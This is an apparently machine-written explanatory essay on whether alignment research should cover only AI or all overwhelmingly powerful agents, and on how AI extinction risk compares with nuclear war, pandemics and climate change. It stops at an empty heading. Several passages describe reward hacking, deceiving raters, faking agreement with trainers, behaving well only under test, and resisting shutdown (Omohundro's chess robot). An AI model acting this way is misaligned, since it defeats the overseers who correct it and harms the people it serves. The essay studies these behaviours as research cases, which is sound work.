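# What alignment research should cover, and how AI risk compares with nuclear war, climate change and other human-caused catastrophes

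## The two questions and how they are connected

Alignment research studies how to make a capable agent act in the interests of the people it affects, and nearly all of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Existential risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. According to *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, researchers in that field treat such events as one class of problems, but distinguish external dangers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, from those that arise within human societies, such as nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and advanced AI. Each field has an open question. Should alignment researchers work on AI alone, or on any agent with enough power to override human interests? And how does the existential risk from AI compare with the risks from other human-caused dangers?

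Suppose three hypothetical agents are each strong enough to override everyone else on Earth. The first is an upload, a computer emulation of a retired schoolteacher's brain. She now thinks ten thousand times faster than her former colleagues, runs in many copies and can edit her own mind. The second is a corporation that has bought the world's ports, grain and power stations and employs more guards than any country has soldiers. The third is an AI model that a laboratory trained to manage supply chains and that has since gained control of the factories, the networks and the drones. All three have plans for the same river valley, where several million people live.

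It makes little difference to the people in the valley which of the three is coming, but it may matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent the eviction. The schoolteacher began with ordinary human affections, though these may have changed since. The corporation needs employees, who can refuse. The model's goals came out of a training process, and its makers can't simply inspect the model to find out what they are. Should one research field deal with all three agents, or is power the only thing they have in common?

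### What the terms mean

In a broad sense, alignment means making an agent's goals and conduct fit the interests or intentions of those it affects or serves. Most researchers use the word more narrowly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) limits it to AI, defining the alignment problem as the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. Even within AI, the word leaves open whose interests or intentions a system should fit. An assistant that helps a terrorist design a virus fits its user's intentions but violates the interests of nearly everyone it affects.

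A sufficiently capable intelligence is any agent, whatever it is made of, that can get its way even when all the people it affects resist together. A dictatorship may come close within its own borders. No agent has this much power over humanity as a whole, so the examples of the schoolteacher, the corporation and the model had to be imaginary.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Broad and Metz noted in *AI could possibly end humanity* (New York Times, September 2026) that companies can still shut off a system that misbehaves, and that some experts expect future systems to resist being shut off. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to make a virus they lack the skill to make unaided. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of losing control but would not change the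 danger of misuse.

The remaining terms describe how bad an outcome is, and writers on AI often use them interchangeably. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies usually set the threshold at a tenth of all people within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. COVID-19 killed well under one percent. If a new pathogen killed a billion people in two years and then stopped spreading, while the survivors kept the farms, power stations and libraries going, that would be a global catastrophe unprecedented in scale. The population might still return to its earlier size within a century or two.

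Extinction would require much more. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across the full range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, which *A Brief History of Existential Risk* includes among the early literary treatments of the idea, imagines such an end. Its hero, Lionel, survives a plague and other disasters that kill every other human being in the last decades of the twenty-first century, leaving the species with no future.

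An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and an inescapable dystopia. A world government that used automated surveillance to detect and crush all opposition, for as long as there were people to rule, would be such a dystopia. Even if it killed no one and kept eight billion people adequately fed, humanity would have permanently lost everything it might otherwise have become.

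Not everyone finds the category clear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took that phrase from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked what could be similarly bad to extinction. The usual answer is permanent tyranny. It is fair to ask whether that is as bad, and whether "permanent" can mean anything a forecaster could check. Both questions also apply to a ranking of existential risks.

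### How the questions arose

The first question is as old as the modern idea of superintelligence. In his late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, including scientific invention, sound judgement and dealing with others. He deliberately left open what such an intellect would run on. His definition excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not regard them as intellects, even though they can do much that no individual can. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

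By 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had set out several routes to the same destination:

- artificial intelligence, which programmers write or train
- whole brain emulation, in which technicians scan a brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer
- biological enhancement, for instance through genetic selection
- interfaces that join brains directly to computers
- better networks and organisations, which link many minds so that the group thinks better than its members could alone.

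Four of the five routes to superintelligence start from human minds, and even the AI route can draw on the human brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom described programmers who borrow computational principles from the brain without copying its biology, and contrasted this with a "top-down" approach that starts from mathematics. A reader of Bostrom in 2014 could reasonably have expected a research field that routinely dealt with enhanced people and emulations.

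The field took a different approach because machine learning produced results. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar shift. Carlsmith begins with a very general worry that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and that people who create agents much cleverer than themselves are playing with fire. That description would cover a schoolteacher in a computer. He then makes a more specific argument, in six premises, about AI systems and the period up to 2070.

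Ngo and colleagues pointed out that most earlier writers had stated the danger in abstract concepts from classical AI, without grounding it in modern machine learning. They restated it for the kind of system that developers now build, a neural network that first learns from a vast body of data and is then trained further on rewards derived from human judgements of its behaviour. One of their examples is a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Human supervisors watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like success. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, or proxy gaming, because the system scores highly on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. An employee with a sales target can do something similar, but correcting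 the claw's behaviour requires fixing the training procedure.

Some critics think the older ideas persist. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Broad and Metz that the public discussion still uses the framing it had before deep learning took off, and that he disagrees with that framing.

The comparison with other catastrophes reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement. It called for making the prevention of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short.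 In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they hoped to open up discussion.

The sentence commits its signatories to less than many people assume, because it gives no probability and doesn't rank the risks. Someone who thought extinction from AI was ten times less likely than a nuclear war could sign it in good conscience if they wanted governments to give priority to both. The headline of the press release made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence also doesn't specify whether the AI escapes control or a person misuses it, and it doesn't mention climate change, although climate scientists were among those who signed.

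In the autumn of 2026 the comparison between AI and other catastrophes returned to the news. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, recounts how Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published his personal estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon quit the company the same day and warned that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Within days Broad and Metz compared AI with asteroids, pandemics, thermonuclear war and climate change, and asked scientists how to keep such threats in proportion. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. That would explain some of the alarm about AI, and it might also explain some of the calm about nuclear weapons.

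On 11 October a commission of the medical journal The Lancet presented a list of 17 global threats to health at a summit in Berlin. It measured threats in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to Anderson, the commission's members expect every threat on the list to cause the loss of at least a billion DALYs by 2100, about twice the toll of COVID-19. Natalia Kanem, the commission's co-chair, singled out two as carrying a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century: nuclear war that leads to global famine, and malicious use of AI, including its use to build biological weapons. The other fifteen include climate change, pandemics and obesity. Kanem acknowledged that obesity is on the same list as nuclear war because the commission defined threats broadly, to cover the largest causes of future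 health loss that policy can still change.

### Where the questions meet

Benthall offers a formula from ordinary risk analysis that helps to show the connection:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard, E the exposure (the value of what the hazard could destroy) and V the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. For human extinction the exposure is enormous, because it includes every life that would otherwise have followed until the sun burns out. Benthall complains that people who debate the risk from "AI" rarely specify the hazard, and nobody can estimate H without first defining it. That definition depends partly on the scope of alignment.

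Whether nuclear war and climate change count as alignment failures depends on which agents alignment covers. If it covers states, a nuclear war that neither population wanted, and that two governments stumbled into through threats and false alarms, would be a clear alignment failure, because two very powerful agents would have acted against the interests of nearly everyone they affected. Climate change would also be one, because firms and governments have failed to serve the people who live with the results. One participant in an online discussion, *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non AI agents*, goes further and calls politicians, laws and credit-scoring systems misaligned to some degree with the people who created them or gave them power. If alignment covers only AI systems, nuclear war is a matter for diplomats and arms controllers, climate change is a matter for energy policy,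 and both are hazards separate from AI.

The definition of "misalignment" changes what a ranking of risks can mean. On the widest reading, misalignment is almost automatically the greatest human-caused risk, because it includes the risks it is being compared with. The narrow reading keeps those risks separate, but someone still has to decide where mixed cases belong. If a terrorist group releases a virus that it designed with the help of an obedient AI model, the Lancet commission's category of malicious use puts the deaths under AI. An epidemiologist could put them under pandemics, and an alignment researcher who works on obedience to the user might find that nothing in the model had gone wrong.

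Still, answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who wants alignment research to cover states and firms can also believe that AI is the most dangerous agent on the list, and it is possible to want the field to cover only AI while worrying more about nuclear weapons.

Some people would limit alignment research to AI because they think the difficulty of the problem, and much of the hope of solving it, comes from specific facts about how developers build AI systems. Others would widen it because they think overwhelming power is dangerous no matter who or what holds it. They rely on the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and on instrumental convergence (agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival). People who take a middle position divide the problem into parts and ask which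 would remain if the agent were a person or an institution.

Some researchers rank AI above other catastrophic risks because they expect systems that could outmanoeuvre any human response. Others give equal or higher rank to dangers that already exist or have already killed people. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that between an escaped AI and an escaped virus, "The worry is the virus." *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, doubts that AI systems act on motives of their own and expects the new risks to look much like the old ones, with governments and criminals using AI as a powerful tool. Some people regard AI chiefly as a risk multiplier that makes wars and pandemics more likely or worse, and others think the ranking depends on whether one counts deaths, years of healthy life or the loss of the whole human future.

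## The case for confining alignment research to AI systems

The online discussion in which one participant called politicians and credit-scoring systems misaligned took place on LessWrong, a forum where people were debating AI risk long before chatbots. It began with a post that proposed a "small reframing" of the field. Its writer thought the danger came less from a system having the wrong goals than from it being superhuman, and asked whether it would matter if the godlike power went to an AI, a person, a business or a government. The post also asked whether you, or a prominent alignment researcher such as Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, would end up harming humanity too if your mind were uploaded to a computer and could improve itself. If not, the writer argued, researchers should find out what makes you safe and give it to an AI. If so, they should look at how people keep large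 and powerful organisations in line today.

One respondent rejected the reframing, in a reply that remains a good short statement of the case for a narrow field. The respondent believed that much of the difficulty of alignment comes from specific facts about how people might build an AI, "especially searching for policies that behave well empirically", and that much of the hope comes from equally specific techniques. (A policy here is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes.) The respondent accepted that designing institutions is an interesting alignment problem, and that the broadest argument for worry, which treats AI as a second intelligent species, might at first sight apply to institutions about equally well. But the respondent doubted that the detailed arguments or the technical remedies would carry over.

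Someone can hold this position and still think governments are extremely dangerous. They only have to believe that making AI safe has too little in common with making governments safe for one field to do both well.

### Goals that come out of training

Developers of modern AI systems are literally "searching for policies." They start with a network of adjustable numbers, run it on an example, score the result and adjust the numbers so that the next result scores slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network behaves well on the examples, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does so for the reason the developers intended. A system whose goal is to help its users and a system whose goal is to get high ratings from them will give the same answers wherever the ratings are accurate, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. They may find out only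 when the system has a chance to raise its ratings by deceiving the people who rate it, as the simulated claw did by accident.

An employer has a similar problem with a new salesman but starts with far more information. The salesman gets hungry, fears prison and probably loves someone. He may cheat on his expenses, but he is very unlikely to want to kill his customers. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion used this difference to answer the thought experiment. If we choose an upload who is decent enough to trust with vast power, then by assumption we have already solved the problem of giving the agent good values. But that person's values came from their upbringing and billions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how to transfer what those processes achieved to a machine.

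The argument assumes that human goals vary much less than the goals that training could produce. It does not require people to be good, and the same participant thought that some people, possibly most, would turn on the rest of us once they had the power to get away with it. The orthogonality thesis supports part of that assumption about goals, since it implies that capable minds with very strange goals are possible, but it does not establish how often training would produce one.

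Alex Flint's *Alignment versus AI alignment* examines which difficulties AI shares with economies, states and firms. One is that developers cannot simply install the right goal. An AI's basic parts are mechanical and have no place for a goal, so developers need a theory of how their choices affect what the assembled system does. Flint sees the same obstacle in a market economy, where no government can make every shopper aim at the general welfare. But shoppers already want food and shelter, and a government can build on those wants.

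### Speed, quality and numbers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a whole that far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence has better thoughts that ordinary minds would not reach by working longer. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that companies come closest to the collective kind, because they can do any amount of thinking that divides into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But they can't write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers they hire, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

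Why don't numbers add up to quality? Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, built a toy model of this for Miles's *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason about the world as broadly as people can). He assumed that the quality of one person's ideas varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. Each member of a team proposes an idea, and the team keeps the best one. The average quality of the winning idea is then

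Q(n) = 100 + 20 × d(n)

where n is the size of the team and d(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n independent tries beats the average. For two people d is 0.56, for a hundred it is 2.51 and for a thousand it is 3.24. That gives scores of about 111, 150 and 165. (Miles read lower figures off his simulation, about 107, 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation of roughly half the one he stated.) On either set of numbers the returns shrink quickly. The first 99 extra people add 50 points and the next 900 add 15. Seven billion people, a case that Miles left to his viewers, would get to about 230.

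Miles thought even this was too generous to companies. Colleagues tend to have the same ideas, so their attempts are not independent, and a company can use its best idea only if the people at the top are able to recognise it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that more or less won the game. If a junior employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the managers would almost certainly have turned it down.

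Miles distinguished throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to any one thing. Companies can have high throughput but are slow to respond, like a disk sent by post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A thousand clerks can add up a long list of numbers very quickly, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Companies react at human speed at best, and usually much more slowly, which is one reason governments sometimes manage to restrain them. Software could have high throughput and also react faster than any person.

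A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that a cleverly enough organised group of ordinary minds might emulate a greater mind, and so gain depth or even speed. The point about depth is hard to refute. In principle, enough clerks could do all of a neural network's arithmetic by hand and get equally good answers, but they would take many lifetimes to produce a sentence. Better organisation may overcome the limit on quality, but not the limit on reaction time, which comes from the people themselves.

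### Corporations and superintelligences

Some people say that corporations are already misaligned superintelligences. According to Miles, they draw very different conclusions from this, mostly along political lines. Some want much tighter control of corporations. Others point out that corporations have made the world rich and conclude that superintelligent AI is nothing to fear. A third group hopes to control AI with the methods that have worked on companies.

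The most thorough reply to all of them is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found. It compares particular abilities, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman in some sense. Through their employees, companies can reason about almost anything, plan on a large scale and understand people well enough to deceive them. They far surpass any individual at work that divides well, such as designing an airliner, but are only about as good as their best person at work that doesn't. If a company the size of Microsoft had had to play Go in 2010, it would have sent its strongest player and lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once beat the rest of the world at chess, even though his opponents cooperated over the internet. The entry suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies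 are usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be off, and can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who has to assume that its odd-looking moves are good. Nobody has to assume this about a corporation's decisions. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake.

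Companies also can't rewrite their employees' brains, and attempts at something similar tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI, however, might be able to improve its own algorithms and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If it also thinks very fast, a laboratory's two-month lead over its nearest rival could become overwhelming.

Companies' dependence on people limits what they are willing to do even more than what they can do. Arbital grants that some companies, such as the tobacco companies, have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. But a tobacco company differs from the paperclip maximiser, a standard imaginary AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips and which takes everyone apart for material. The company consists entirely of people who would balk at being turned into paperclips. A manager who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would also risk prison,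 while the company would collect most of the benefit. And every company is surrounded by competitors, governments and trading partners that think as fast as it does.

The LessWrong respondent made the same point about institutions in general, which tend to be weak when they act against interests that their members or constituents share. The respondent considered this a difference of degree, but one large enough to amount to a difference in kind. Another participant said that all of today's superhuman agents consist of people talking to each other, which helps a lot to keep them aligned. Someone objected that people talking to each other are already severely misaligned, because big owners of capital exploit everyone else, and that YouTube is better at picking irresistible videos than most of its users are. The participant who had brought up superhuman agents agreed with all of this, having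 claimed only that human members help.

The argument depends on whose interests are shared. The slave trade's investors and crews shared interests, but the enslaved people were not among the members whose refusal could have stopped the ships. Governments have killed millions of outsiders and despised minorities with the cooperation of their officials. The argument gives good reason to think that an institution made of people won't deliberately kill everyone, including its own members, but little reason to think it will spare anyone those members are willing to sacrifice. It also assumes that institutions will keep needing people, which AI may change.

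A commenter on the Arbital entry about efficiency disputed the line it draws, arguing that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, and that most discussions of superintelligence concern systems that are smarter in some ways. That seems right, since an AI that makes obvious strategic blunders could still do terrible damage if it were fast enough and ran in a million copies. The commenter also expected many solutions for AI to work on organisations, and thought people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation than when they picture an idealised human, but still considered the AI problem much more important and wanted to keep the term "value alignment" for it.

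### Tools that exist only for machines

A laboratory can put the same AI model through the same situation ten thousand times, changing one word each time, without carrying anything over from one run to the next. It can save a version of the model and return to it later. It can record every number the network computes while answering a question, look for a pattern that goes with lying, suppress that pattern and see whether the answers change. If the results are bad, it can train the model again.

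Researchers can't restart a ministry of defence from the same point with one rule changed, as they can with an AI system. Its officials remember earlier inspections and can keep their thoughts private. Flint's examples of what a founder can do to align a company include repeating a clear mission statement and promoting people who take well-judged risks. These are sensible measures that managers have long used, but they don't let the founder run such an experiment on the company.

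Even an alignment technique modelled on institutions needs machines. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recommended iterated distillation and amplification, an attempt to give AI whatever makes groups of people manageable. Researchers train a model to imitate a person very well, then run many copies of it as a giant bureaucracy, which can handle harder problems than one copy could. They then train a new model to imitate the whole bureaucracy, and repeat the process with that model. No government could do this with civil servants, because it can't copy them or compress a department into one person.

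This doesn't show that the tools are good enough. A pattern that accompanies lying in one experiment may be absent in the next, and a model might behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. But researchers can check for these problems by running more experiments, while people who study how states behave in a nuclear crisis have only a handful of cases and can't produce more.

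### The argument for specialising

Flint's essay suggests what researchers would work on if alignment research covered every sufficiently capable intelligence, although Flint wants fields to exchange insights and is not arguing for a narrow field. Flint breaks any alignment problem into five parts: an intelligent system, a model of that system, a working statement of what we want from it, a theory of how our interventions change its behaviour, and the practical know-how to carry them out. For an economy, the system is a society of households and firms, the aim might be the greatest total welfare, and the theory is microeconomics. For a system of courts, the theory combines game theory, ethics and political science. For a company, there are theories of management and incentives. Flint also includes a person who wants to save electricity and trains himself to turn off the lights, using a theory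 of habits.

Each of these theories already has a profession that works on it, but the theory for AI barely exists. If the field included the alignment of states and firms, most of the qualified newcomers would be economists, lawyers and political scientists, because those subjects already have established experts. They would reasonably want to discuss constitutions and antitrust law. Few people in the field would then work on how to tell whether a network's goal is to help or to get a high score, and no other field is devoted to that question. A reply to Flint's essay observed that the disciplines that study human values and the engineering disciplines are mostly very far apart.

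Alignment research would also use its terms less precisely if it covered more than AI. Flint listed rapid iteration among the ways to align a young company with its purpose. A commenter pointed out that rapid iteration helps a company pursue almost any purpose, so it makes the company more capable without making it more aligned. This distinction is easy to miss in a discussion of company management, but it is vital for AI, because a technique that makes a system more capable without improving its goals may make matters worse.

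One more researcher might do more good working on AI, because huge numbers of regulators, lawyers, journalists and trade unionists already work to restrain companies and governments. Arbital calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. This is too harsh on people who worry about both, and some critics of corporate power think the two dangers are the same. Arbital's argument is more persuasive as advice to a young engineer choosing a career.

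The specialisation argument is about how to divide labour, so it can't show that AI is more dangerous than states. It also doesn't justify ignorance of other fields. For example, alignment researchers often use Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people aim at it, which came from an economist writing about monetary policy.

### Models trained on human writing

The view that alignment research should cover only AI systems took shape when people pictured advanced AI as wholly alien. Today's language models begin by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing, which teaches them a good deal about promises, embarrassment and kindness. If their goals come partly from us, the claim that training carries nothing over from human upbringing looks too strong, and methods that work on people might also work on these models.

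One answer is that AI may not always resemble people. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) accepts that AI is currently a model of humans, and that a group of AI agents is a model of human society, but points out that companies optimise for profit and researchers for citations, which could soon end the resemblance for good. Analogies with people would then be pointless.

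The resemblance may also be shallower than it looks. To predict human writing well, a model has to be able to produce both a poisoner's diary and a nurse's. Which character the finished system resembles depends on later training with rewards, and that training can be gamed in the same way as before.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, more radically, that the motives of a safe AI need not resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually meets that gives it an opportunity to go rogue. This weakens one argument for the narrow view, because if strange motives can be safe, the strangeness of an AI's goals is less alarming than the argument from training suggests. But it also supports the narrow view. A model that has behaved well in a million conversations may never have had a real chance to copy itself out of the laboratory, so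 its record is weak evidence of what it would do with one. Finding that out is a job for people who can build the situation and test the model in it. According to the essay, hard problems remain, such as an AI that obeys the letter of a prohibition while taking the nearest harmful route it doesn't cover, or one that fakes agreement with its trainers.

If the resemblance between AI systems and institutions is deep and lasting, alignment researchers will have more to learn from people who design institutions than supporters of the narrow view think. A company can treat its customers badly even when every employee sincerely tries to treat them well, and a system of a thousand individually aligned models could go wrong in the same way.

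## The case for covering any sufficiently capable intelligence

People who want to widen alignment research think the danger from powerful agents comes from how goals, incentives and power combine, and that it matters much less whether the agent is a computer, a person or an organization. For example, if a company treats its customers badly even though every employee means well, studying the employees one at a time won't reveal the fault.

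Proponents of this broader coverage want different things. Some want a common theory of why powerful agents end up acting against the people they affect. Some want common methods that would work on a ministry or an uploaded mind as well as on an AI model. Others want a common research budget, so that whoever funds work on AI also funds work on firms and states. An argument for one of these may not support the others. Ornithologists and aircraft engineers, for example, rely on the same aerodynamics, but they use different methods and nobody expects them to share a grant.

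### Agents in general

The common theory starts from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave both ideas their standard wording. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than many people mean by it. His thesis can therefore hold even if a truly wise being would see that cruelty is wrong. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Monday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

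Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will probably seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal may not prevent this. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recount them, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

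Neither thesis specifies what the agent is made of. The rest of the paper is mostly about machines, and its subtitle refers to "advanced artificial agents", but Bostrom also applies instrumental convergence to people. People who want very different things from life share the instrumental goal of filing a tax return, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of those things. He also points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons. An agent has an instrumental reason to want better technology only if it stands to gain from it.

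Bostrom was building on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it will resist being unplugged. It will also resist being made to play checkers, and it may rob a bank to pay for chess tutors. In a conference talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said he didn't care whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, but all his examples at that stage were kinds of AI. He went further in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), writing that the argument doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, and that the same drives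 appear in animals, people, corporations and political groups that pursue simplistic goals.

The argument can stretch that far because it needs so little. Omohundro took his model of a rational agent from economics. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks that outcome is if it takes the action, and U(o) is how much the agent values the outcome. The agent scores an action by multiplying P(o | a) by U(o) for each outcome and adding up the results. An agent can't bring about the outcomes it values after it has been destroyed, so for most choices of U, any action that lets someone destroy it will get a low score. The formula is the same whether the agent runs on neurons or transistors.

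Real agents only approximate the formula, and Omohundro's talk explains why they might come closer to it over time. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You will drive in circles, and anyone who notices can make money from you. Animals and businesses with such faults lose out to their rivals, so competition pushes both towards more consistent behaviour. But it acts only on the faults that some rival is currently exploiting. An AI that can redesign itself could look for all its faults before any rival exploited them, which would make it fit the formula better than any firm does.

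In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, applied the same kind of thinking to companies. He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small, but thought people had overlooked the artificial agents they already live with. A corporation has goals, makes plans and acts on them. It is also distinct from its most powerful members. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Companies that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors behave as if they had a drive to survive, whereas a robot may or may not have one. Kuipers thought the danger to humans was subjugation rather than extinction, and compared their position to that of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of dying out.

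These arguments support a common theory well, but they leave a lot open, including which final goals an agent will have. If the agent were an upload, Bostrom would look first at the person it came from, because it might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. He also warns that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to pursue ever more resources. Most companies and states face such competition. The theory therefore explains why an ordinary shipping company is much less dangerous than one that owns all the world's ports.

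Omohundro also hoped for common methods. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he compared his chess robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess. By the estimates he gives, sociopaths make up 4% of the population, 20% of prisoners and more than half of the people convicted of serious crimes, yet laws and police usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted designers to build cooperative goals into machines and society to place the machines within a similar legal structure. This is reasonable for machines that the police can catch, but laws restrain sociopaths partly because a sociopath is no stronger than the police.

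### Contracts with gaps

Economists have reached a related conclusion without assuming that anyone has strange goals. They study the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting an agent who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent always does what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts are routinely impossible, and that AI developers face the same obstacle when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training.

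One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties didn't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, so the agreement is less complete than it looks.

The reasons contracts have such gaps apply quite closely to AI. Neither lawyers nor developers can imagine every case, and both drafting and engineering cost money. A court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify, just as a developer can't use a reward that no known technique can teach. Sometimes lawyers and developers leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled around the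 targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to define the right reward for each.

A worker has interests of her own and needs a reason to put her employer's first, whereas an AI system, at least in principle, has only the goal its designers give it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this difference shrinks as soon as the reward departs from what the designers wanted, because the system can then earn a high reward at their expense, just as an employee can benefit at her employer's.

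If the problems are alike, some of the remedies may be too. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by their pupils' test scores. A bonus for scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is valuable but hard to measure. By the same reasoning, AI developers should sometimes make a reward weaker than they could. A self-driving car that gets a strong reward for arriving quickly may never learn to let other drivers in, because courtesy is hard to reward reliably.

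Another idea comes from the job market, where employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability if getting one is much harder for less able people. In the same way, a system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of its alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more by being corrected than a well-aligned one does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize that a cunning system could undermine this signal by asking for advice only where it already agreed with its supervisors and doing as it liked elsewhere.

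Their most important example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase in its path, and it knocks the vase over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar source of norms outside the reward function. They don't think developers could simply program in one community's rules. The boxes might contain medical supplies for dying people, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same people.

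The contract argument supports common methods better than the two theses do, because economists have already worked out some of the tools. But the tools carry over only partly. Courts and custom already fill the gaps in the mover's contract, while developers would have to build something that does the same for the robot. Part of that work looks easier than it did in 2018, since a modern language model can explain why one shouldn't knock over vases. Making sure the model acts on that explanation is harder. A gap in a contract also only allows an agent to do something unwanted, and whether it does so depends on its goals.

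### Institutions that shape AI

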